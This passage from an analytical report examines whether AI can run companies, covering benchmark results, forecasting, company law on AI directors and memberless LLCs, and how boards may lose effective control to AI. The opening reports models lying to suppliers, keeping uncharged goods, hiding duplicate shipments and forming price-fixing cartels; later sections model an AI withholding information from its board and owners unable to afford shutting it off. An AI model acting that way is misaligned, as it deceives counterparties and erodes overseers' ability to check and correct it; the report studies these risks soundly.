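Some of the models also earned their money dishonestly. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in view or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

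In a competitive version of the test, several models run machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, and Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. A real company that agreed to fix prices could pay far more in fines than it earned from the agreement.

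The instructions partly explain this behaviour, since they tell the model that only the bank balance counts. But GPT-6 Astra had the same instructions, never lied and earned the most, so dishonesty was evidently not necessary for a high score. Owners who care how their company makes its money would have to test for dishonesty separately.

### Running a larger company

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes the most ambitious simulation so far. In it, 344 students and senior bank executives ran a car company in a game modelled on the US car industry. They tried to raise the company's market value for as long as possible before a simulated board dismissed them. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game and beat the best human players on nearly every measure, including profit and market share, but the board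 dismissed it sooner.

The model did well while conditions were stable and badly after sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. It had optimised for growth and kept too little in reserve. Good results in ordinary years can hide this kind of weakness. If a policy raises a firm's value by 10% in each of four years and halves it in the fifth, the firm ends up worth 27% less than when it started (1.1^4 × 0.5 = 0.73), even though the policy would have looked successful after four years.

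GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might plan better for shocks. But the game would favour newer models too, because it gives each player the relevant figures, a fixed list of choices and quick results. Few major decisions in real companies come with any of these.

Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders sold an earlier AI company to Microsoft, plans to test an AI on a real firm. In July 2026 it announced it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and put an AI in charge of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026) also lists hiring. People would handle only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents and filing taxes. Skyfall aims to double the firm's revenue within six months and says it will publish any failures.

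Even if Skyfall had bought a firm on the day of the announcement, the six months would run until January 2027, so the test could not have finished by early December. Revenue is also a poor measure of success, because an AI could double it by selling at a loss, as Claudius did with metal cubes, or by spending heavily on advertising. Profit after the cost of the AI would be a better measure, preferably compared with the profit of similar firms run by people. The AI takes over only after the purchase, so the experiment won't show whether AI can choose which company to buy.

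### Forecasting as a test of judgement

Major decisions depend on judgements about the future, and AI now makes some of these about as well as the best people. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

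The points equal 100 × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots, while a lead of 0.26 points means about 0.3% more. In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and had never been won by an AI.

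Better forecasts can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a company can buy a rival for $100 million, and the rival will be worth $150 million if the two firms combine well and $40 million if they don't. On average, the purchase makes money only if the chance of success is above 54.5%. At 60% the expected gain is $6 million, and at 50% the expected loss is $5 million. A forecaster who can reliably tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance could therefore show the company whether to buy.

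However, forecasting is only part of making a major decision. Metaculus writes the questions and settles them within months. A board considering whether to buy a rival has to work out which questions to ask, what the rival would be worth in each case, and whether a partnership would be better than a purchase. It also sees only the outcome of the option it chooses, so if it declines to buy, it never learns how the purchase would have gone. The forecasting results are strong evidence that AI can advise on major decisions, but weaker evidence that it could make them unaided.

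### The case for AI executives

Heads of AI companies have begun to suggest that AI could do their own jobs. In November 2025 Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. The same month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the BBC that a chief executive's work might be one of the easier things for AI to do one day. Both men sell AI, and neither offered evidence. Petersson, who also has an interest in AI managers, by contrast expects top executives to keep their jobs but have few people beneath them.

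The best argument for AI executives is that they could take in far more information than a person can. If 10,000 employees each write 1,000 words a day, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 667 hours to read one day's output. Chief executives therefore rely on summaries from managers, who have reasons to make their departments look good. An AI could read the original contracts, complaints and test results. McEnteggart notes that it could also point out when a director seems to be deciding against the facts.

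Speed is more useful for some decisions than for others. An online shop gains from changing its prices within minutes of a rival. A merger takes months because of negotiations, regulators and shareholder votes, so choosing the target in an hour instead of a week would hardly matter. Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, describes the job as making hundreds of decisions a week from thousands of data points. That description fits an operations manager better than a chief executive, who may be remembered for three or four decisions in a decade.

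The cost of a manager matters most in small firms. A year of Vending-Bench costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, while a vending machine that earns $15,000 could not cover a manager's salary. At a company with $1 billion in profits, replacing a chief executive who earns $20 million would raise profits by at most 2%. Overpaying by 10% for a $2 billion acquisition would cost $200 million, or ten years of that salary. Large companies would therefore have good reason to pay more for whichever makes better decisions, a person or an AI.

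AI can also be more consistent. It does not get tired or defend a project because it championed it earlier, and a board could test it on a thousand invented crises before giving it any authority, which would be impractical with a human candidate. Past cases would be a less reliable test, since a model may have learned their outcomes from its training data. But software is not automatically consistent. In the shops, Claudius reversed its own policy on discounts within days.

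### Objections and replies

Companies get little feedback on their major decisions, and it comes slowly. Suppose an executive makes the right choice 60% of the time. A board would need to see about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from coin-tossing, with a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill. A shop that makes 50 pricing decisions a week reaches that number in three weeks, while a company that makes two acquisitions a year would take 75 years. The same lack of feedback makes it hard to train AI on such decisions.

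Human executives have the same problem, and boards appoint them anyway. AI has an advantage, because a thousand companies could use the same model and pool their results. If each company made two acquisitions a year, the pool would grow by 2,000 acquisitions a year. But those results would not be independent. If the model overvalued software firms, a thousand companies would overpay for them at once, and competition among the companies would push prices up further.

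Tacit knowledge, which people have but never write down, is another obstacle. A chief executive may know from a remark over dinner that a large customer is unhappy, or know that a certain manager's forecasts are always too optimistic. AI did worst on Epoch AI's tasks, where it had to gather context for itself. Companies could record more meetings and calls to capture this knowledge, though people who know that an AI is listening may say the important things elsewhere. An AI could discover the manager's optimism for itself by comparing old forecasts with results.

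Rivals could also exploit an AI's predictability. A competitor who knows which model runs a company can rent the same model and practise on it in private to see how it responds to a price cut or a false rumour. If each trick has a one in 1,000 chance of working, a rival who tries 1,000 different tricks has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. Nobody can rehearse like this against a human chief executive. The company could make its AI harder to copy by giving it private information and instructions, or by having it choose at random between options that are about equally good. Vendo's rejection of the forged letter suggests that models have also become harder to fool since reporters emptied the vending machine, but a rival in a takeover battle would have much more to gain from fooling one than the reporters did.

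Directors also have to know when to trust the advice. Freebairn asks how anyone can test whether an algorithm's answer is right, and worries that boards will fall into a new kind of groupthink if they all rely on a tool that few of them understand. The Metaculus comparisons provide such a test for forecasts. To test a strategy, directors can ask for the assumptions and check the most important ones, or put the same question to another developer's model. Both take time, so a board that checks properly loses some of the speed that made AI attractive.

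Finally, lenders, employees and regulators want a person who will answer for a decision, and McEnteggart points out that a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law. A company can formally meet this objection by having a human executive approve whatever the AI decides. But if that executive has an hour to review a recommendation based on 10 million words of company records, their approval does little to prevent a bad decision, even though they can be blamed for it. Andon Labs' arrangement in San Francisco works better because the decisions are small. Andon Labs employs Luna's staff itself, with guaranteed pay, and its people could check in an afternoon whether dismissing one late worker is justified.

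## Who the law allows to run a company

An AI that outperformed every human executive would still need legal authority, its own or someone else's, before its decisions could bind a company. Company law generally reserves board seats for people, has few rules about who may hold executive posts, and lets directors delegate a great deal. In the table below, "natural person" means a human being, not a company.

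| Question | Delaware | United Kingdom | Germany (stock corporations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May an AI be a director? | No. Every director must be a natural person | No. A director must be a legal person, and at least one must be a natural person | No. Every member of the management board must be a natural person |
| May an AI be an officer? | No express ban, but the statute refers to officers as persons | No general rule about executive titles | No, because the management board members are the top executives |
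| How much may directors delegate? | Most management, but not mergers or changes to the bylaws | Much of it, but directors must use their own judgement | Preparation and routine work, but not the leadership of the company |

### Directors

Delaware's company law matters more than any other state's, because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors", and each director to be a natural person.

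The same section allows a corporation's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, to give the board's powers to some other "person or persons". LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provided that it would have no board and that another company, BA 230 LLC, would manage it. Delaware accepted the filing. An AI is not a legal person, so a certificate could not name the AI itself, but it could name a company that an AI runs.

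Even if a filing is accepted, a court could still rule the arrangement invalid. The arrangement would also be of little use to large listed companies, because the main US stock exchanges require them to have independent directors.

In the UK, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. The others may be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a ban on companies serving as directors, with room for exceptions, but left the starting date to ministers. Where that ban does not apply, a company run by an AI could be a director alongside a single human.

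Section 251 of the same act treats a person outside the board as a shadow director if the board usually follows that person's instructions. An AI that a board always obeys would not qualify, since it is not a person. A majority shareholder who wrote the AI's goals might qualify, and would then owe the company some of a director's duties.

German law is more restrictive. Under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board directs the company on its own responsibility, and its members must be natural persons with full legal capacity. Members of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the management board, must also be natural persons.

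### Officers

Section 142 of the Delaware law lets a corporation's bylaws or board decide which officers it has and what their titles and duties are. It does not require officers to be natural persons. The corporation needs enough officers to sign legal documents and share certificates, and one of them must keep a record of the meetings of directors and shareholders.

The drafters evidently had people in mind, because the section covers offices that fall vacant by death and allows "the same person" to hold several. Officers also owe the corporation duties of care and loyalty, and a court cannot enforce a duty against software. The safer reading is therefore that an AI cannot hold an office in Delaware, but a company can still call an AI its chief executive while a human officer signs the documents. The UK has no general rule about who may use the title of chief executive either, so the title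 alone gives an AI no legal power there.

### How much directors may delegate

The words "under the direction of" allow a board to leave daily management to others, and boards of large companies leave nearly all of it to executives. Delaware law does not forbid the people who do this work to use software. A board could therefore authorise an AI to set prices, choose suppliers and hire staff within limits, as long as the directors could change the limits or withdraw the authority.

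Some decisions have to stay with the full board. For corporations formed since July 1996, section 141 bars a committee of directors from changing the bylaws. It also bars a committee from approving a merger or anything else the statute requires shareholders to vote on, except the election or removal of directors. Since a board cannot delegate these decisions to a committee of its own members, it presumably cannot delegate them to an AI either.

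Directors can give an AI some control over when a decision takes effect. They may sign a consent that takes effect only when a specified event happens. The event must happen within 60 days, and the directors must be able to revoke the consent until then. For example, they could agree to buy a factory if its price falls below $20 million within 60 days, and have an AI watch the price. But they could not use this rule to approve in advance whatever the AI might decide over the next five years.

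Section 173 of the UK Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They may follow an AI's advice, but each director must decide that the advice is right. In Germany, the management board is itself responsible for directing the company, so it may have others prepare a decision about strategy but must make that decision itself.

### What a court would ask of the board

Suppose an AI recommends that a Delaware corporation buy a rival for $500 million and sends the directors a 200-page analysis. They approve the purchase in ten minutes without opening it, and the rival turns out to be nearly worthless.

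Delaware courts do not normally second-guess a business decision that turns out badly. They presume that directors acted in good faith and informed themselves first, and a shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption. In the closest precedent, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union were grossly negligent when they approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation, without reading the merger agreement.

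The directors might reply that they had relied on an expert. Section 141 fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on any "other person" whom the company selected with reasonable care and whom the directors reasonably believe to be an expert on the matter. An AI is not an officer, employee, committee or person, although a court might treat some of its output as company records. The directors would have a stronger defense if the head of finance had checked the AI's analysis and presented it as an officer's report. Even then, the Trans Union court required reliance to be in good faith and not blind, and directors cannot easily claim they relied on a report they never opened.

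No Delaware court seems to have decided a case like this one. Under the existing rules, a judge would probably want to know:

- what the directors had read or asked before they voted, and how much time they had
- who chose the AI, and what evidence they had that it could value companies
- whether anyone with relevant expertise had checked the analysis
- whether the directors had ignored warnings, such as earlier valuations by the same system that proved badly wrong
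- who had set the AI's goals, and whether that person stood to gain from the purchase

Careless directors would often avoid paying damages anyway. After the Trans Union case, Delaware let corporations protect directors from personal liability for breaches of the duty of care, and most large ones have done so. This would probably protect a board that negligently rushed one decision, but it does not cover bad faith, which could include routinely approving the AI's recommendations unread, because the directors would know they were not doing their job.

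Directors also have a duty of oversight, which they breach if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems or knowingly ignore what it reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A company that lets an AI run its purchasing would similarly need regular reports on the AI's errors. Reports written by the AI itself would be weak evidence of oversight.

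### A company without members

Some lawyers think that an AI could run a company with no humans in charge at all. Their argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a US form of business that protects its owners from its debts, as a corporation does. The owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

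1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The software would still not be a legal person, but the LLC is one, and it would own property, make contracts and go to court as the software determined. The software would not have to be very intelligent, and an online service that resells storage space might be enough. The software would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that does not answer a lawsuit loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

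The fourth step is the controversial one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

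Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejects this reading. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Scherer also expects courts to find the result absurd and reject this reading of the statutes. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly provides for a period without members. Virginia even lets people form an LLC before it has any members.

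Bayern's reading of the wording is more convincing, but legislators probably wrote these rules for more ordinary situations, such as the death of a sole owner or an LLC that a law firm sets up in advance for a future client. A judge could accept a gap of several months in those situations but refuse to accept a permanent one. The LLC would then dissolve, though it could continue to exist for years while someone sold its assets and paid its debts.

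Courts might also hesitate to undo what such a company had already done. In one of Bayern's examples, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the house is worth $390,000 by the time the neighbours find out that a robot controls the LLC. If a judge cancelled the sale, the seller would get back a more valuable house, although nobody had cheated them.

The same result may be possible without removing every member. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything, although 11 reliable opponents would be enough to block a change. Other states would probably recognise the company too, because US courts generally decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

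### Would such companies be dangerous?

LoPucki agrees that people can create companies like these, and argues that most types of company in most countries would allow it. Bayern favours experimenting with them, but LoPucki thinks they would be a serious threat, especially in the hands of criminals. A company gives software an identity it can use to open a bank account, rent an office and sue people who owe it money.

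Bayern answers that software can already do all of this with the help of one willing human. LoPucki replies that the human makes a difference, because a human controller might refuse to do something cruel, and the police can threaten that person with prison. Software acting alone can also copy itself into new companies in other countries without having to recruit a human accomplice each time. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning such companies, and a company that copied itself into all ten could expect to survive in one. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

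LoPucki's distinction is a good one, but the human may be a director in little more than name. In some offshore centres, professional nominee directors sign whatever the owner tells them to, although the law requires them to act in the company's interests. LoPucki cites two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would have less than half an hour a year for each. An AI that could hire such directors would have little need for a company without humans.

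In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expect AI to take over first in "self-driving subsidiaries", companies with narrow functions inside a larger group. This seems more likely than a memberless LLC, because the parent company keeps the profits and can step in when something goes wrong. They argue that company law, which has mostly focused on stopping managers from cheating shareholders, would then have to concentrate on the harm badly designed systems do to outsiders.

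### Whether anyone has tried it

No court seems to have ruled on a memberless company run by software. The nearest thing to a test of the paperwork is the BA 230 Corporation, which LoPucki, a law professor, set up. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, repeat Nay's earlier argument that the laws of several states don't clearly prevent an AI from operating a company alone. However, the lack of a clear ban is weaker than permission, and both are promoting a bill to create a new kind of company for AI agents.

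Recent attempts to set up companies for AI agents have still involved a human. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) describes an AI agent, Manfred, that obtained a federal tax number through a single-member LLC. The application form requires a "responsible party", who must be a natural person with ultimate effective control of the company. If Manfred really controls the LLC, it is hard to see who could truthfully sign as that person. The financial company Meow sells a similar service. According to its *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, a customer can form an LLC for an AI agent in fifteen minutes, but must name a beneficial owner and verify their identity.

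Tax forms and banks may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the LLC statutes. A founder could get the tax number and bank account before withdrawing. But the founder would then have to hide the change from the tax authority and the bank, and the scheme would fail once somebody checked.

### Blockchain companies and laws against AI personhood

Some states have changed their laws for businesses that run partly on code. Since 2021, Wyoming has let decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) register as a type of LLC. Members of a DAO typically vote through a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), and programs called smart contracts carry out the results. Bayern notes that a Vermont statute similarly lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology".

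These laws are a weak precedent for an AI executive. A typical smart contract follows a fixed rule, such as paying a supplier once 60% of members have approved the invoice, whereas an AI agent would choose the supplier. Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would recognise AI agents as company managers, but Quinn reports that nobody had introduced it by 19 November 2026.

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, along with animals, objects and features of the environment. Utah passed a law in 2024 forbidding its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

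Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or serving as officers, directors or managers, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. LegiPlex's *Ohio House Bill HB469* adds that owners or users would be responsible for any harm their AI causes. The Ohio House's page, *House Bill 469*, showed the bill still in a House committee in April 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends at the end of the year. A Missouri bill contains nearly the same prohibitions, according to a summary from the Missouri House.

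| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | DAOs can register as LLCs | Law since 2021 |
| Idaho | No personhood for AI | Law since 2022 |
| Utah | No recognition of AI as a legal person | Law since 2024 |
| Ohio | No personhood for AI, and no AI officers, directors or managers | In committee in April 2026 |
| Delaware | AI agents as managers of a new type of company | Draft, not introduced by 19 November 2026 |

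The Idaho and Utah laws would probably not stop Bayern's scheme, because it doesn't require the software to be a legal person. The software acts through an LLC, which already is one. Ohio's ban on AI managers comes closer to stopping it, but an LLC formed in another state could argue that Ohio law doesn't govern its internal management. A company could also have a human chief executive who follows an AI's every recommendation, without appointing the AI to any position.

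### A ruinous contract

Suppose a Delaware manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy its materials. The agent agrees to buy 20,000 tonnes of steel a year for five years at $1,000 a tonne, when the market price is $700. If that price stays the same, the company will overpay by $6 million a year, or $30 million in total. The company's assets, net of its other debts, are worth $12 million.

The AI itself is neither a party to the contract nor liable for it. Michalski explains in *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) that robots are property and that nobody can sue them. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because the law requires both an agent and the principal it acts for to be persons.

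The contract very likely binds the company. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed the terms. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that a cryptocurrency platform had no right to cancel trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges considered what the programmer had known when writing the software.

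The manufacturer would have a better defence if the steel supplier had known that something was wrong. For example, the manufacturer might have told the supplier that its AI could not commit more than $1 million without a manager's signature. A limit that existed only in the AI's private instructions would probably not help, because the supplier could not have known about it. If the supplier had tricked the AI with a forged price list, the manufacturer could try to cancel the contract for fraud.

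If the contract stands and the company refuses to perform it, the supplier can claim the difference between the contract price and the market price, or about $30 million. With $12 million available, the supplier would recover about 40% of that. The shareholders would lose their investment but would not normally owe anything more.

The company, or whoever takes charge of it in bankruptcy, could try to recover money from the AI's developer or from the company's directors. The developer would probably point to a clause in its terms of service that limits its liability, perhaps to a year's fees. The directors would be fairly safe if they had tested the AI, capped its spending and read reports on its purchases, but less so if they had let it sign contracts of any size and never asked what it was buying.

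German law might also make owners liable for letting AI run their company. Shareholders in a private limited company (GmbH) must compensate the company for any resulting damage if they knowingly or through gross negligence let someone who may not be a director run the business. The rule, which LoPucki quotes, refers to a "person", so a court would first have to decide whether it covers software.

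If one of Bayern's memberless LLCs had signed the same contract, the supplier would have no directors or shareholders to pursue. With assets of $200,000, the LLC could pay less than 1% of what it owed. The supplier might try to sue the founder, but LoPucki warns that people could set up such companies to escape liability, by giving the software a general goal and giving up control before it does any harm.

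## Legal control and effective control of a firm

An executive who approves whatever an AI decides has all the legal authority of the job but may have little influence over what the company does. Lawyers and economists have studied a similar gap between legal authority and actual control since the 1930s, when managers seemed to be taking control of companies from the owners.

### Owners who do not control

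In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the shareholders of large US companies owned them largely in name. As EBSCO's *Berle and Means Discuss Corporate Control* summarises the argument, shareholders are often passive, while managers control the business and may not act in the shareholders' interests. One of the book's main examples was the telephone company AT&T.

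Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, replaced the usual distinction between ownership and management with three concepts. Ownership is an interest in the enterprise, control is power over its major decisions, and management is the work of running it. The owner of a corner shop usually has all three, but in a large company they can belong to three different groups.

Small shareholders have a good reason to stay passive. Suppose someone who owns 0.1% of a company suspects that a planned purchase will lose it $100 million. Investigating the purchase and campaigning against it would cost $1 million, but stopping it would save this shareholder only $100,000. Only a shareholder who owned more than 1% would save more than they spent.

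Later research has challenged Berle and Means. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, accept that ownership and control have varied widely among US public companies, but still consider the separation of the two a suitable starting point. A founder who holds most of the votes can control a company in a way that a million small shareholders can't.

AI could take control from managers as well as from owners. Legal control is the right to decide for a firm, and a lawyer can establish who has it by reading statutes, company documents and contracts. Effective control is the power to determine what the firm actually does, and it is harder to trace.

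Who has effective control depends on whether the company would have acted differently if the directors had wanted a different outcome, or if the AI had recommended something else. The answers can vary by type of decision, and several parties can each have some effective control.

Choosing is also different from controlling. A taxi driver chooses the route, but the passenger decides the destination. Similarly, an AI might choose all of a firm's suppliers using the owners' criteria, and switch suppliers as soon as the owners changed those criteria. The owners would then keep much of the effective control over purchasing.

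### A model of who decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew the same distinction in different words. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior (such as a board) and a subordinate (such as a manager) can carry out one of several projects. The projects look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that nobody would want to choose at random. Both parties try to learn what the projects are worth, and there are three possible results:

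1. The superior learns enough, with probability E, and chooses the project that the superior likes best.
2. The superior learns nothing but the subordinate does, with probability e. The subordinate proposes a favourite project, and the superior approves it for fear of picking something worse.
3. Neither learns anything, and they do nothing.

The subordinate's proposal therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − E) × e. The table uses invented values of E and e to compare a human manager with an AI that nearly always finds a good project but whose proposals are hard to check.

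| | Human manager | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the superior learns enough (E) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the subordinate learns enough (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The superior chooses | 50% | 10% |
| The subordinate's proposal decides | 25% | 85.5% |
| Nothing happens | 25% | 4.5% |

The superior has the same legal rights in both columns and can reject any proposal, but the AI's proposals determine the outcome more than three times as often as the human manager's.

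A sensible board would check a capable AI less. In the model, the gain from a little more checking is proportional to 1 − αe, where α is the chance that the subordinate's favourite project is also the superior's. If α is 0.8, this is 0.6 with the human manager and 0.24 with the AI. If the cost of checking rises with the square of E, the level of checking, a board that chose an E of 0.5 with the human manager would choose 0.2 with the AI, or 0.1 if the AI's proposals were also twice as costly to check.

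Losing control in this way can benefit the superior. If the superior's favourite project is worth B and any other is worth nothing, the superior can expect B × [E + (1 − E)eα], before subtracting the cost of checking. That is 0.70B with a human manager whose α is 0.8, compared with 0.78B for an AI with the same α and 0.91B for an AI whose α is 0.95. The owners do better with the AI as long as its choice matches theirs at least 70% of the time.

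However, a board that rarely checks may not notice if α falls. Suppose a company makes 20 major decisions a year and its board properly examines two. If α fell from 0.95 to 0.8, there would be a 64% chance (0.8^2) that neither check found a bad proposal.

The model may also explain why people could keep legal control while effective control moves to AI. According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates work harder when a superior gives up the right to decide, because people put less effort into proposals that somebody may overrule. A company gets little of this benefit from an AI, which works just as hard after a rejection, so the company has little reason to give it formal rights. The AI can decide most questions through its proposals without them.

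Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate's real authority also increases when, among other conditions, the superior has too much to supervise or decisions are urgent. Both conditions apply to an executive supervising a hundred AI agents that act within minutes.

A capable subordinate can also have more reason to keep the superior uninformed. In the model, subordinates share what they know only if β, the fraction of their own benefit they can expect when the superior chooses, is greater than e. A manager with an e of 0.5 would share information if β were above 0.5, but an AI with an e of 0.95 would need a β above 0.95. This applies only if the AI's aim differs from the company's. Narrow instructions could cause that, as when Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments after being told that only its bank balance counted.

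### Three hard cases

A board's approval rate does not show how much control it has. The directors might approve all of the AI's proposals because they never read them, or because the AI has learned what they would reject and doesn't propose it. In the second case the directors have a great deal of effective control, although they never use their veto.

A company could test whether its board still has effective control by planting bad proposals. If the directors would normally catch half of them, the chance that they would approve ten in a row is about 0.1% (0.5^10). A board that approved all ten would almost certainly have lost effective control over such decisions. Its approval might still matter in law, because directors who do not read what they sign can breach their duties.

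Suppose an executive can overrule the AI, and gets a $100,000 bonus for doing so if right but loses a job worth $1 million if wrong. Nobody blames an executive who follows the AI. It then makes sense to overrule the AI only when the executive is at least 91% sure, since 0.91 × $100,000 is about the same as 0.09 × $1 million.

If a wrong decision costs the company as much as a right one earns, the company would want the executive to overrule the AI whenever the executive was more than 50% sure the AI was wrong. Between 50% and 91%, the executive thinks the AI is probably wrong but lets its decision stand. The executive has the legal power to overrule the AI but has reason to use that power only in the clearest cases. The board caused this and could reverse it by punishing executives equally for bad decisions they made and bad decisions they let through.

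Suppose an AI runs all the operations of a company worth $1 billion, and switching it off would stop the business for months and cost $400 million. The owners would switch it off to prevent a $600 million loss, but not to prevent it from overpaying by $50 million for a warehouse. They therefore have little effective control over decisions that would lose the company less than $400 million.

Aghion and Tirole call a milder version of this "contingent delegation", in which a superior takes authority back only when the stakes are high, because doing so has a high cost. The owners' control therefore depends on the cost of switching. If having a second AI system ready to take over cut that cost to $20 million, the owners could afford to stop the warehouse purchase too. A company also could not survive dismissing all its employees in one day, but it can replace them one at a time. That may be impossible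 with a single AI system that does everything.

### A supplier that can change the model

Most companies that use AI will rent it from a developer, and the developer can change how the model behaves. A US appeals court considered this power in September 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling.

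Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. In March, Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. One reason was that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Another was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made officials doubt whether the software would keep working.

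At a hearing in May, the government warned of an "operational veto" and of built-in software restrictions it did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

The court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority read the relevant 2018 law as covering any supplier that can manipulate a product's design or operation in a way that denies its use, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Henderson wrote that "manipulate" in this law means subversive and deceptive acts, and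 that the law was not meant to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on how customers use its product.

The ruling may not be final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In August, a federal judge in California had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the judge thought the Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, because it had kept pursuing work with Anthropic.

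The majority's point about new versions also applies to ordinary companies. An insurer whose claims agent runs on a rented model could refuse every update, but the agent would then fall behind those of its rivals. If the insurer accepts updates, it can test each one on 1,000 old claims. This test would almost certainly detect a change that affected 1% of claims, but it would have a 90% chance of missing a change that affected one claim in 10,000 (0.9999^1000).

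The possibility of such a change does not give the supplier effective control over the insurer. The court decided only that the department had enough support for its view of the risk, not that Anthropic had changed Claude to obstruct the military. The department also stopped using the product, which a customer under the supplier's control could not have done. But leaving a supplier can mean losing access to products the customer may still want. While the government was defending its decision in May, it was also trying to work out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

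The managers of an AI supplier decide how to train its model, so any control the supplier has over the companies that rent the model belongs to people. If a thousand insurers rented the same model, those managers would have some influence over all of them. A company's owners could therefore lose effective control to another company even if no AI pursued aims of its own.

### How competition could move control to AI

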